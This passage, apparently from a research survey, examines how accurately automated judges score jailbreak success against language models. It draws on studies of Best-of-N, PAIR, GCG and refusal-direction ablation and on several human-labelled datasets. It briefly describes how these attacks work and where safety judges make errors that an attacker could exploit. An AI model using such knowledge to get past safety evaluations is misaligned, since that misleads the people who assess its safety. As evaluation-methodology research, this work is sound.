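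The researchers collected the hardest outputs in a dataset called JudgeStressTest. It contains 971 outputs from a balanced set, and at most one of the four judges matched the human label on each. These judges were bound to do badly on outputs chosen because they got them wrong, so the researchers also tested whether such outputs were hard for a judge not used to select them. They left out one judge at a time, picked the hard outputs using the other three, and scored the judge they had left out (last two columns of the table). When the other three were all wrong, Llama Guard 3's agreement with the human labels fell from 54% to 17%, and even the *HarmBench* classifier's fell to 30%.

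The size of the dataset also suggests that the judges tend to fail on the same outputs. If the four judges made independent mistakes at their overall rates, at most one would be right on about 24% of the outputs. If the 971 outputs come from the 2,746 in the main comparison, the real share is 35%. "Coin flip" therefore describes how often the judges are right, but not how their errors overlap. The judges all seem to treat certain features of the text as signs of harm that the human raters did not.

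Some of the 971 outputs may be hard only because their human label is wrong. Judges that classify such an output correctly would all disagree with the label, so the selection rule would include it. If one label in twenty is wrong, as in the calculation above, the balanced set contains about 275 mislabelled outputs, and many of them could be among the 971. Anyone who wants to use JudgeStressTest to rank new judges should have a second person label it first.

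### False positives that accumulate with repeated sampling

The researchers argue that low agreement favours attacks that sample many responses, which would distort comparisons between attacks. If false positives are independent, they accumulate over repeated attempts according to the formula given earlier. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would count about 39.5% of requests as successful jailbreaks after 50 attempts each, even if the target model never produced anything harmful.

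Sampling also lowers precision, because most of the extra responses are harmless. Suppose an attack collects 10,000 responses, 50 of them harmful, and the judge has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. The judge flags 45 harmful responses and 199 harmless ones, so its precision is only 18%, even though its error rates would look excellent in an ordinary validation. This may partly explain why a low share of the outputs flagged by StrongREJECT were harmful. That low share does not contradict the small errors that Souly and colleagues measured for the same judge.

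*A Coin Flip for Safety* roughly estimates the effect on published results by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. In its featured example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The success rates of several other attacks also fell substantially, though the paper gives these results only as charts.

The researchers also followed several attacks from early to late steps. Human-rated harmfulness stayed roughly flat, judge scores did not rise consistently, and the outputs did not become easier to judge. This suggests that the extra optimisation did little to make responses more harmful. The researchers acknowledge that harmfulness also stayed flat partly because StrongREJECT had already removed most refusals, which made it fairly high from the start. A shift from refusals to answers would hardly show up in this sample.

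None of this shows that Best-of-N fails. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the original paper on the attack, reported success rates of 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 samples per request. They used GPT-4o with the *HarmBench* grading prompt as the judge. Because they knew that repeated sampling could exploit the judge's errors, they read every output it flagged and reclassified the false positives by hand. They used a lenient criterion, counting any information relevant to the harmful request, even if it was incomplete.

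Human review also introduced an error in the other direction. The attack stopped once the judge reported a success. If a person later rejected that output, the request usually counted as a failure, even though more samples might have produced a real success. Hughes and colleagues believe this explains why the success rates for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 levelled off at high sample counts. The correction in *A Coin Flip for Safety* is a reason to distrust Best-of-N results that rely on a judge alone, but the original figures also relied on human review.

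In a smaller test of repeated sampling without any attack, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, with the wording unchanged. With one attempt per request, none of their three judges reported a success. With 100 attempts, phrase matching reported success on every request, the fine-tuned classifier on 80% and the prompted StrongREJECT-style grader on 50%. One of the researchers read outputs and informally estimated, without written criteria, that the true figure was about 42%. Some responses without refusal phrases were incoherent text containing words from the request.

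The grader therefore reported 25 broken requests where the reader found about 21. The formula might suggest a much larger error. With a 1% false positive rate and 100 independent chances, about 18 of the other 29 requests would have been falsely counted as successes. Most repeated responses from a model that usually refuses are probably plain refusals, which a competent judge rarely misreads, so the formula should not apply a false positive rate measured on difficult outputs to every response. The comparison is loose because it is unclear from the paper whether the grader scored all 100 responses or only one chosen by another model.

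Randomness in the judge causes a different kind of false positive. A language model's temperature sets how random its output is, and above zero a judge can give the same response different verdicts on different runs. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) tested counting an attack as successful only after several harmful verdicts in a row. The tests used two sizes of Llama Guard 3, five target models and four attacks: Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP (which explores a tree of rewritten prompts) and Crescendo (which works towards the request over several turns).

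Requiring ten verdicts instead of one cut the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. The largest drop was for Best-of-N on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while PAIR's rate fell from 96% to 80%. Setting the judge's temperature to zero eliminated the drop, so judge randomness caused all of it. The experiments were small, and some success rates were based on only ten requests, so one changed verdict would move the rate by ten percentage points.

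Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row also removes real successes. If a judge recognises a harmful response 90% of the time on each run, the response has only a 35% chance of passing. Monteuuis and colleagues report no human labels in these comparisons, so the drop cannot be read as a count of false positives. Setting the temperature to zero is simpler, but it only makes the verdict repeatable, and the verdict can still be wrong.

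The two studies also differ on whether judge errors change which attack looks best. In *The Great Pretender*, PAIR stayed ahead of TAP, and TAP ahead of Best-of-N, however many verdicts the researchers required. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, correcting for judge errors moved Best-of-N from first place to last. These results are compatible. Random verdicts can lower all the attacks' scores by similar amounts, while a shared error in judging one attack's outputs affects that attack's score most. Repeating the same judge would not reveal a shared error.

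### More flagged outputs and easier requests

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 21.6% of flagged outputs are harmful, as in the paper's full labelled set, a researcher would need 13 independent flagged outputs for a 95% chance that at least one is harmful. But outputs for the same request are not independent. If the target model never gives a harmful answer to a particular request, a judge may flag 13 evasive responses to it and be wrong about all of them. Collecting more outputs then makes the researcher more confident in a false result, unless someone reads them.

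They also recommend using requests that judges handle well. They ranked the 100 requests by average agreement between judges and people, and kept the top 41 as a benchmark called ReliableBench. Average agreement on these was 70%, compared with 57% or 53% for all 100 (the paper gives both figures).

Part of that gain probably comes from chance, because the researchers chose the 41 requests using the same labels on which they measured the 70%. Requests on which the judges happened to do well were more likely to be selected. If the researchers used the balanced set, each request had about 27 outputs on average. With so few, picking the top 41 would raise the average by roughly five to nine points even if all requests were equally hard. The researchers show that the selected requests stay easier across different attacks and target models, but they report no test on newly labelled outputs.

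The balancing may also have contributed, because it equalised harmful and harmless outputs for each attack and target model, not for each request. If nearly all the outputs for one request were harmful, a judge that labelled every output harmful would score well on that request without being able to distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones. Even on the requests where the judges do best, 70% agreement means that they contradict the human label on three outputs in ten.

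## The case that agreement means little until harm is defined

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that nobody can say how accurate a judge is without a precise rule for what counts as a successful attack. People who trust automated judges and people who distrust them both treat the human label as the right answer, but a label can only be right under such a rule, and jailbreak studies seldom state theirs precisely. Chouldechova and colleagues cite several published accuracy figures in their own paper and urge caution in reading them for this reason.

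Suppose two people label the same 100 replies from the detective-novel chatbot (the numbers are invented). The chatbot names the real murderer in 25 replies and the wrong character in 15. In the other 60 it refuses or changes the subject. One person counts every reply that tries to name the murderer as harmful, much as the *HarmBench* rule would. The other counts only replies that give the ending away. A judge flags 39 replies: 24 with the right name, 14 with a wrong name and 1 with no name.

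| | Reader who counts any attempt | Reader who counts only the right name |
|---|---|---|
| Successes according to the reader | 40 | 25 |
| Judge's agreement | 97% | 84% |
| Judge's precision | 97% | 62% |
| Judge's recall | 95% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Neither reader made a mistake, and the judge gave the same verdicts both times. Yet the first reader would report that the judge is nearly perfect, and the second that almost two in five of the successes it counted are false. They would also prefer different judges, because one that flagged only the 25 right names would agree with the second reader on every reply and with the first on 85%.

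### Concept, definition and judge

Chouldechova and colleagues take their framework from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things like democracy or the health of an economy. The framework separates steps that jailbreak studies tend to combine. Researchers start with a broad concept such as safety, which people understand in many ways. In systematisation, they turn the concept into an exact definition, here a success criterion that determines whether the attack worked for any given request and response. In operationalisation, they build tools to apply the definition at scale, such as a judge and a list of requests. They then run the attacks to get the numbers.

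On this account, a judge's accuracy is how often its verdicts match the criterion for harm. Human labels help estimate this only if the raters applied the same criterion.

An exact definition can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A simple text search would apply that definition with 100% accuracy but wouldn't measure safety at all. Labelled outputs can show where a judge departs from the definition, but whether the definition fits the concept has to be argued, however many labels are collected.

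The same problem affects the requests. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 of them to match uses that AI companies' policies prohibit, and reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the political category. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. They found one request that would clearly have broken the policy if a model had complied, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly harmless. Many of the ten ask whether the model *can* do something forbidden, so a truthful "yes" could be mistaken for a jailbreak. When one request asked for persuasive scripts for calling constituents, Llama 3 supplied a template so generic that the researchers doubted it could be called persuasive. Even if a judge detected compliance with these requests perfectly, the success rate would not show how often the models broke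 the policy.

### One judge, two success rates

Even after researchers define harm, scoring everything with the same judge can produce misleading comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two target models, and the judge labels about 80% of each model's outputs correctly. The expected ASR based on the judge's labels is nevertheless 46% for one model and 60% for the other.

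The formula given earlier shows why. Those figures fit a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second. Both pairs give 80% agreement, but the judge's errors are mostly missed successes on the first model and mostly false positives on the second. A reader would see a 14-point difference in safety between two equally vulnerable models, and a validation that reported only overall agreement would not reveal the problem.

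They also cite real studies. In a 2024 paper presenting an attack, Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that both of their judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. In the same paper, the attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge. The two judges rank the models in opposite order, so at least one ranking must be wrong under any single definition of success, although the figures don't show which.

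*HarmBench* found that success rates fell as target models wrote longer responses, so it held response length constant. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that this removes the problem. Extra text at the end of a harmful response doesn't usually make it harmless, so a falling success rate suggests that the judge's errors depend on length.

An undefined success criterion can also hide a difference in the number of attempts. The paper that introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies only a model's sampling settings, reported a success rate of 89%, against 31% for GCG. The researchers sampled 392 responses per request for Generation Exploitation and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, but generated only one for GCG, so the two rates would not be comparable even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled Llama 2 7B 50 times on each of the 160 unmodified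 requests, at a very high temperature, and got at least one reported success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in Chu and colleagues' study had reached 88% on that model, with up to about 50 tries and a different judge.

A judge's results also depend on the input it is given. When Hong and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, gave the *HarmBench* judge the original request instead of the attacker's rewritten prompt, the success rate it measured on the same saved outputs differed by 71 to 87 percentage points. That judge checks whether a response is an instance of a stated behaviour, so changing the stated behaviour changes what it checks for.

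### Where studies get their criteria

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) looked at how often researchers write a criterion. They searched six publication venues and databases in June 2025 for papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Of 433 papers, 76 met their conditions for inclusion, and 66 of those reported an attack success rate.

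Only 5 of the 76 papers developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the model doing the evaluation, and 23 gave none. Some papers combined approaches. Most papers (53) also reused an existing list of risks.

Borrowing a definition is acceptable in itself and can make papers easier to compare, but a researcher who picks a judge also picks its criterion, perhaps without noticing. One judge prompt in the review contains little more than a request for a harm rating from 1 to 5. Another lists 14 categories of harm, from animal abuse to terrorism.

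The counts cover papers that describe their work as red teaming and also matched the words "framework", "taxonomy" or "guideline". They may not hold for jailbreak papers that use other terms. Only one person coded each paper before the two reviewers checked the codes together, so there is no figure for how consistently they classified the definitions.

Criteria in other recent work vary just as widely. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) requires a response to be relevant, factually correct, in the right order where order matters, and complete enough to use. The paper acknowledges that looser rules are possible and that its own may miss responses a model should still have refused. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) instructs its judge to count even partial compliance as compliance, then uses a separate harmfulness score to identify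 which responses were "truly harmful".

### Eight evaluators on the same outputs

Wan and colleagues also tested whether the choice matters. They ran all 520 requests from AdvBench, the dataset that the reviewed papers reused most, on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B using two attacks, GCG and refusal-direction ablation, which alters a model's internal activity so that it largely stops refusing. They scored the resulting 2,080 responses with eight evaluators: phrase matching, three classifiers and GPT-4o with four different prompts.

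The first author labelled the 1,040 GCG responses without seeing the evaluators' verdicts and found 48 successes. The table gives the results for those responses.

| Evaluator | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 3 | Missed successes | False alarms | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Phrase matching | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
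| *HarmBench* classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the responses, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes. So they disagreed on most of the responses that determine the success rate.

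The *HarmBench* classifier made Llama 2 look more vulnerable than Llama 3, and OpenAI Moderation made Llama 3 look more vulnerable. The human labels showed little difference, and the other six evaluators put the two models within one percentage point of each other. Someone who used only one of the first two evaluators could therefore have concluded that either model was safer, depending on which evaluator they chose. But only the OpenAI Moderation difference remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

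That significant difference has little to do with how one defines harm. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that were not successful attacks according to the human labels. Phrase matching identified 32 of them as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The service receives the response without the request and flags the mention of a bomb. Flagging those 32 responses is an error under any sensible criterion, because a refusal is not a successful attack.

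The *HarmBench* result is harder to categorize. The classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 successes, and 14 of those misses were responses to misinformation requests, such as fake news or fake reviews. A stricter definition of harm might explain this, but the rules in the best GPT-4o prompt closely resemble the written *HarmBench* criteria, and GPT-4o missed only 9 successes across both models. Two judges can evidently apply nearly the same rules differently.

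Wan and colleagues accept that some of the disagreement is error, and they treat comparisons between their four prompts as indicative because the prompts differ in several ways. A ninth evaluator, which they left out of the comparison, is a clearer case of a mismatched definition. This toxicity classifier flagged 3 of the 1,040 responses and none of the 48 successes. It looks for toxic language, but harmful instructions are usually politely worded.

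### Moving the cut-off

The criterion for success can also change after the judge has scored the responses. On the 1–5 scale, Wan and colleagues first counted scores of 3 and above as successes, which gave an ASR of 4.6% and a kappa of 0.65. Some of the papers they reviewed count only the maximum score as a success. Applying that rule to the same scores cut the ASR to 1.3% and kappa to 0.31.

The 0–10 judge was much less sensitive to the choice of cut-off. Its scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, so the ASR only varied between 5.6% and 6.2%. How much a cut-off matters therefore depends on how many of a judge's scores fall in the middle of its scale, which a reader can't tell from the ASR.

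Papers use many different cut-offs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts human ratings of 3 and above, while *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* counts judge scores of 4 and above. One of the labelled sets Mu used has three labels: failed, partially successful and successful. Mu counted partially successful as a success. Counting it as a failure would test the judges against different answers, even though the raters' work was the same.

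### Compliance and consequence

Much of the disagreement about criteria concerns two questions that Wan and colleagues separate: whether the model did what the request asked (instruction compliance) and whether the output could plausibly cause harm (harmful consequence).

In one of their examples, a user asks for fake news and the model writes an obvious joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, adding that it is false. The model has arguably complied, but nobody is likely to believe the headline. In a similar case from the experiment, Llama 3 invented a story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged the story for violence, while the *HarmBench* classifier and the best GPT-4o prompt treated it as parody and did not count it as misinformation. The empty jailbreaks that Souly and colleagues described raise the same issue.

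Wan and colleagues' annotation rule depends on the severity of the request. For weapons, hacking and serious violence, an attack counts as successful if the model agrees and gives steps towards the goal, even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news, defamation and insults, the content must be plausibly harmful, so obvious jokes don't count. When a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but gave a recipe for sauce, the annotator labelled the attack a failure because the model hadn't carried out the request.

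This rule is reasonable, but so are others. Someone who studies whether safety training holds might count the fake headline because the model should have declined, while someone who worries about dangerous capabilities might not count weapon instructions that don't work. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a method for judging safety against a changeable policy, reports that *HarmBench* labels flip when the question is whether a response breaks a policy. Under its policy criterion, actionable help is often enough for an unsafe verdict, even with disclaimers or a hypothetical framing.

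Ambiguity about compliance can cause large disagreements between judges. *BanglaShield* (2026), a safety benchmark for prompts in Bangla, used two automated judges on 24,267 responses. They agreed on whether the target model had behaved correctly in 81.9% of cases, but on whether it had complied in only 48.2%, mainly because they applied "complied" differently to partial or redirecting responses. A judge might mark a response as compliant but give it a compliance degree of zero.

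Human annotators can also disagree consistently. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, two annotators used the same written guide to label 400 responses. On 28 of them, one annotator saw a refusal and the other saw compliance without harm. The same person chose "refusal" in 27 of those 28 cases, whereas slips of attention would have split them about evenly. The two seem to have drawn the line between these labels in different places, and a judge tested against only one of them would have been held to that person's line.

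The kappas in Wan and colleagues' table have the same weakness. They measure agreement with one annotator, who was also an author and wrote the criterion after a pilot round. Another annotator's labels could rank the evaluators differently, so the researchers call their labels one explicit reference and do not treat them as ground truth. There were also only 48 successes, partly because the researchers ran GCG with less computing power than its creators used. The two target models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may fail in ways that are easier or harder to judge. Llama Guard 3 ran without the hazard list in its official template, so it lacked part of its own criterion.

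### The case for a fixed criterion

Even someone who accepts this argument could think it sets too high a standard. A benchmark needs a definition of harm that everybody uses, even if it isn't the correct one. Schools can compare exam results without agreeing on what intelligence is. If two attacks are tested on the same requests and scored by the same judge under the same rule, the difference between their scores is informative even to someone who would have defined harm differently.

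Raters can apply a fixed rule consistently. In *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), three experts followed the same instructions to label the last response in each of 100 conversations, and they all agreed on 91. The judge matched all 91 of those labels and the majority vote on 7 of the other 9, for 98% agreement overall. The paper notes that the judge measures faithful completion of a request rather than direct harm, so it only makes sense to use it on requests that are harmful to begin with. Stating that restriction gives the 98% a clear meaning.

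Mu's comparison also supports the reply. The six judges used different definitions of success, yet JADES, which breaks a request into weighted sub-questions, came first on both labelled sets, followed by StrongREJECT. The sets came from different teams, each of which had also designed one of the six judges, so shared assumptions could have favoured a team's own judge. But JADES also came first on the other team's set, with 95.2% agreement. The ranking of judges may therefore be less sensitive to the definition than the invented example suggests, although Mu did not relabel the same responses under a second criterion.

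Large differences between attacks also persist when the judge changes. Refusal-direction ablation had a higher success rate than GCG under all eight of Wan and colleagues' evaluators, by 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the evaluator and the target model. A researcher who only wants to know which of those two attacks breaks more refusals doesn't need to settle the parody question first.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that standardising an experiment is not enough, because a shared judge can still make different errors on different target models and attacks. An identical procedure is also not always necessary. Comparing toxic speech in English and French, for example, requires the same definition of toxicity but different tools to detect it. Researchers need to hold the criterion fixed and check the judge's error rates separately for each combination of model and attack. In a study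 with eight attacks and three target models, that means 24 sets of error rates.

A fixed criterion also limits what a ranking of attacks can show. Suppose one attack gets the detective-novel chatbot to name a murderer in 40 of 100 replies, 10 of them correctly, and another gets a name in 30 of 100, 28 of them correctly. A benchmark that counts attempts will always rank the first attack higher because it makes the chatbot comply more often, even though the second spoils the book more often. Its raters may agree perfectly, but a publisher who reads the ranking as a measure of spoiled endings will defend against the wrong attack.

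## Human-labelled sets of attack outputs and how they were annotated

All three views draw their evidence from responses that people have labelled. The *HarmBench* and *JailbreakBench* teams each labelled a set to choose a judge for their own benchmark. Since late 2024, researchers have published several more sets, mostly to compare judges with one another:

- Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *JAILJUDGE*, labelled 4,500 outputs, plus 6,300 in ten languages.
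- Chu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *JADES*, labelled 400 outputs and named the set JailbreakQR.
- Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, labelled 11,100 outputs and named the set HAJailBench.
- Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, labelled 330 outputs and named the set JailMeter-Eva.
- Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, labelled 859 outputs to check the judge for a benchmark run by MLCommons, an industry consortium.

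A judge's agreement with one of these sets depends on the judge, which outputs the researchers collected, what they asked the raters to decide, and which labels they had someone check.

### Requests, attacks and target models

HAJailBench is the largest set, but it contains only 100 different requests, all from *JailbreakBench*. Lin and colleagues sent them to 11 target-model configurations, from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-5, both as plain requests and with 11 attacks. They did not try every attack on every target model. The set has 11,100 outputs, enough for 111 of the 132 possible pairings of a model with an attack or the plain request.

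The share of harmful outputs in HAJailBench varies widely between attacks. It is 4.9% for plain requests, 6.7% for GCG, 19.4% for PAIR and 58.8% for Actor, a multi-turn attack. A judge that called every output harmless would agree with the labels on 93% of the GCG outputs but only 41% of the Actor outputs, so agreement over the whole set is a poor guide to agreement on any single attack.

Liu and colleagues took their requests from AdvBench and two other public collections. They balanced the main set by topic, with about 300 outputs for each of 14 hazards and another 300 for safe prompts, but not by attack:

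- 2,061 outputs answer requests that a language model rewrote in the manner of PAIR.
- 1,032 come from seven published attacks, including GCG and PAIR itself.
- 305 combine a request with a jailbreak template that people had shared on sites such as Reddit and Discord.
- 1,102 answer plain requests or GPT-4 paraphrases of them, with no attack at all.

The responses come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four families of open models, some with added defences. According to the paper's text, 66.4% of the main set is jailbroken, but its chart shows 33.6%, and only 33.6% fits the precision and recall the paper reports for each judge.

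The outputs in ten languages involve no optimised attacks, and people judged 11.4% of them jailbroken. The share ranges from 2.5% in Javanese to 18.3% in Vietnamese. With 630 outputs per language, Javanese has about 16 jailbroken outputs, too few to measure a judge's recall precisely. If a judge caught 12 of the 16, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from about 51% to 90%.

For JailbreakQR, Chu and colleagues combined the *JailbreakBench* requests with those of JailbreakRadar, an earlier benchmark, to get 260 requests. They ran five attacks on Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, leaving out some attack-model pairings. They then drew 400 of the 4,160 responses at random, and raters judged 64% of this sample at least partly successful.

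That is a surprisingly high share for a random sample. Chu and colleagues also ran the same pairings of attack and target model on the 100 *JailbreakBench* requests alone. They scored the outputs with JADES, their automated judge, which had agreed almost perfectly with the raters on JailbreakQR, and found an average success rate of 39%. The other 160 requests probably explain the difference, since a success rate of roughly 80% on those would bring the average up to 64%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the political questions among those 160 requests were mostly borderline or harmless. If other categories have the same weakness, many of the successes in JailbreakQR may be answers that a model was free to give.

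JailMeter-Eva has a single target model, GPT-4o mini. Huang and colleagues wrote 60 requests, ten in each of six categories, and ran 11 attacks on each, for 660 responses. They then removed every response with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I apologize", because most judges handle those easily, leaving 330 labelled outputs. Of these, 73 (22%) were successful attacks. Mu tested six judges on the same 330 outputs. If the filter removed only failures, the success rate on all 660 responses was 11%.

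The filter may also have removed some difficult outputs, such as responses that open with a refusal and then comply, which *HarmBench* tested separately. The other sets kept their refusals. About 27% of JailbreakQR outputs contain a refusal phrase, according to the phrase-matching figures.

Maple and colleagues started from only 15 requests, which they call seed prompts. Using every prompt with each of ten attacks on each of 12 systems would have produced 1,800 responses, but the labelled set contains 859.

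As with the small checks described earlier, repeated requests make a set less informative than its size suggests. Survey researchers adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outputs per request and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same request. Nobody has published ρ for these sets. If ρ were 0.1, the 11,100 outputs in HAJailBench would be equivalent to about 925 independent ones, and the 859 MLCommons outputs to about 130. JailbreakQR, where few outputs share a request, would still be equivalent to about 350. HAJailBench, the largest set, is about 28 times the size of JailbreakQR but would contain less than three times as much information about a judge's overall accuracy.

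Liu and colleagues also used WildGuardTest, an earlier human-labelled set of more than 1,700 outputs that includes prompts from real users. Their results imply that about 16% of its outputs are harmful. Sets that cover the same topics may still use different categories. Maple and colleagues note that SORRY-Bench, JailbreakBench and other benchmarks each define their own hazards, so a result for a hazard on one benchmark does not carry over to another.

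### What the raters had to decide

Suppose someone asks the detective-novel chatbot who the murderer is and how he did it, and the chatbot gives only the name. Under the JailMeter-Eva criterion, an attack succeeds only if the response is complete, clear and on topic, so this response would probably count as a failure. JailbreakQR raters choose between failed, partially successful and successful, and would probably label it partially successful. Chu and colleagues treat that label as a success when they need a yes-or-no label. If they counted only full successes, the share of harmful outputs would drop from 64% to 29%.

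HAJailBench raters gave each response a score from 1 to 10 for how much it would help someone do harm. Scores of 1 and 2 were for refusals and irrelevant text, 5 and 6 for partial or ambiguous help, and 9 and 10 for direct, detailed instructions. Lin and colleagues told the raters to ignore style and to score the response, not the request.

The yes-or-no labels in *JAILJUDGE* use a much broader criterion. Raters learned nine rules, and a response that violates them counts as jailbroken. Some of the rules prohibit hateful or illegal content, but others require accurate information and a referral to a professional when the model discusses medicine or law. A model could break the accuracy and referral rules while answering an innocent question.

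Maple and colleagues had each response scored from 0 to 2 on legitimization, the degree to which it treats the hazardous behaviour as acceptable, and on enablement, the degree to which it helps someone carry it out. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. A response that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it is a violation because it scores 0 for legitimization but 2 for enablement. A response that goes along with the request as if it were routine but gives no useful information may also be a violation, because willing compliance alone can earn a 2 for legitimization. For privacy and sexual content, only the enablement score is used.

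The table summarises the sets. Dashes mark missing details, and the base rate for HAJailBench is an unweighted average over the 12 attack conditions.

| | JAILJUDGE, main set | JAILJUDGE, ten languages | HAJailBench | JailbreakQR | JailMeter-Eva | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 4,500 | 6,300 | 11,100 | 400 | 330 | 859 |
| Source requests | three collections, plus paraphrases | – | 100 | 260 | 60 | 15 |
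| Attacks | seven published, plus templates and model rewrites | none optimised | 11, plus plain requests | 5 | 11 | 10 |
| Target models | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, four open families | same | 11 configurations | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Labels | yes or no | yes or no | 1 to 10 | three labels | yes or no | two scores, then yes or no |
| Raters per output | one; several if GPT-4 disagrees | same | one; three if scores spread | three | – | one; nine on 40 outputs |
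| Disagreements | majority vote | majority vote | majority of three score bands | majority vote | – | – |
| Refusals | kept | kept | kept | kept | removed | – |
| Base rate | 34% | 11% | about 29% | 64% | 22% | – |

Only JailbreakQR had three people label every output. Their agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.823), and they wrote a reason whenever they chose "failed" or "partially successful". There may be no majority label, however, because the three raters can each choose a different one.

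### When a model decides which labels to check

Three human ratings for each of 11,100 outputs would be expensive. Liu and colleagues put the total cost of their project, including training data, above $100,000. Like Lin and colleagues, they saved money by using language models to decide which human labels to recheck.

In *JAILJUDGE*, a person and GPT-4 both labelled each output. Their label stood if they agreed; otherwise, several people labelled the output again and the majority decided.

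Lin and colleagues used a similar scheme with scores. One person and two model judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek, each scored the output from 1 to 10. If the highest and lowest of the three scores were more than two points apart, two more people scored the output without seeing the models' scores. The researchers then sorted the human scores into three bands as safe (1 to 4), suspicious (5 and 6) or unsafe (7 to 10). The final score was the average of the scores in the band that had the most. Human scores of 4, 7 and 8, for example, would give 7.5. If each band got one score, the final score was a 5 or a 6.

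Both schemes miss an error when the person and the models make the same mistake, because nobody reviews that output. In an invented example, a person and a model each give yes-or-no labels to 1,000 outputs. Each is wrong on 100 outputs, 50 of which are the same. Even if the reviewers are always right, those 50 outputs keep their wrong labels.

| | Outputs | Reviewed | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
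| Both right | 850 | no | right |
| Only the person wrong | 50 | yes | right |
| Only the model wrong | 50 | yes | right |
| Both wrong | 50 | no | wrong |

The final labels are 95% correct, up from 90% for the person alone. But the model now agrees with the final labels on 950 outputs, so testing it on this set would show 95% agreement, even though it is right only 90% of the time. A different judge that is also right 90% of the time, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the person's or the model's, would get only 86%, nine points lower for the same accuracy.

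The person and the model would have to share many mistakes for the effect to be this large. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on only about 10 of the 1,000 outputs. But some responses are likely to mislead both, such as a long, neatly numbered answer with nothing usable in it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges fail on the same requests as each other, and a hurried rater may fail on them too.

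The two-point rule in HAJailBench also causes problems because it ignores the bands. If the person gives a 6 and both models an 8, the scores are only two points apart, so nobody checks the output and it stays "suspicious", although both models scored it as unsafe. If the person gives a 10 and both models a 7, two more people have to score an output that all three scores already mark as unsafe. Lin and colleagues also told raters to put borderline cases in the middle of the scale and rely on the review to resolve them. But if the person and both models all give a 5, there is no review, and the ambiguous output keeps its single human score.

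How far this distorts the published results is unclear. Lin and colleagues report neither how many outputs were reviewed nor how often the raters agreed. GPT-4o helped select the outputs for review and later scored highest of all the judges on the set, but it is a strong model and might have come first anyway. In *JAILJUDGE*, the review can only raise GPT-4's original agreement with the labels. Yet GPT-4 with three published judging prompts matched the final labels on only 75% to 83% of the main set, so the labels do not simply reproduce GPT-4's judgements.

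Using a model to find doubtful labels is still efficient. In the invented example, reviewing the 100 disputed outputs corrects 50 of the person's mistakes, while reviewing 100 random outputs would correct about 10. Researchers could keep most of that efficiency and also measure the shared mistakes by reviewing some undisputed outputs. A random 200 of the 900 undisputed outputs would contain about 11 wrong labels, enough to reveal the problem. Neither paper describes such a check.

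### Sets from the developers of judges

Each of the five teams also developed a judge and tested it on its own labelled set. The team's own judge ranked first in *JAILJUDGE*, on JailbreakQR and on JailMeter-Eva, and second to GPT-4o on HAJailBench. MLCommons used its labelled set to choose among candidate judges, so the judge it chose was bound to do comparatively well on that set.

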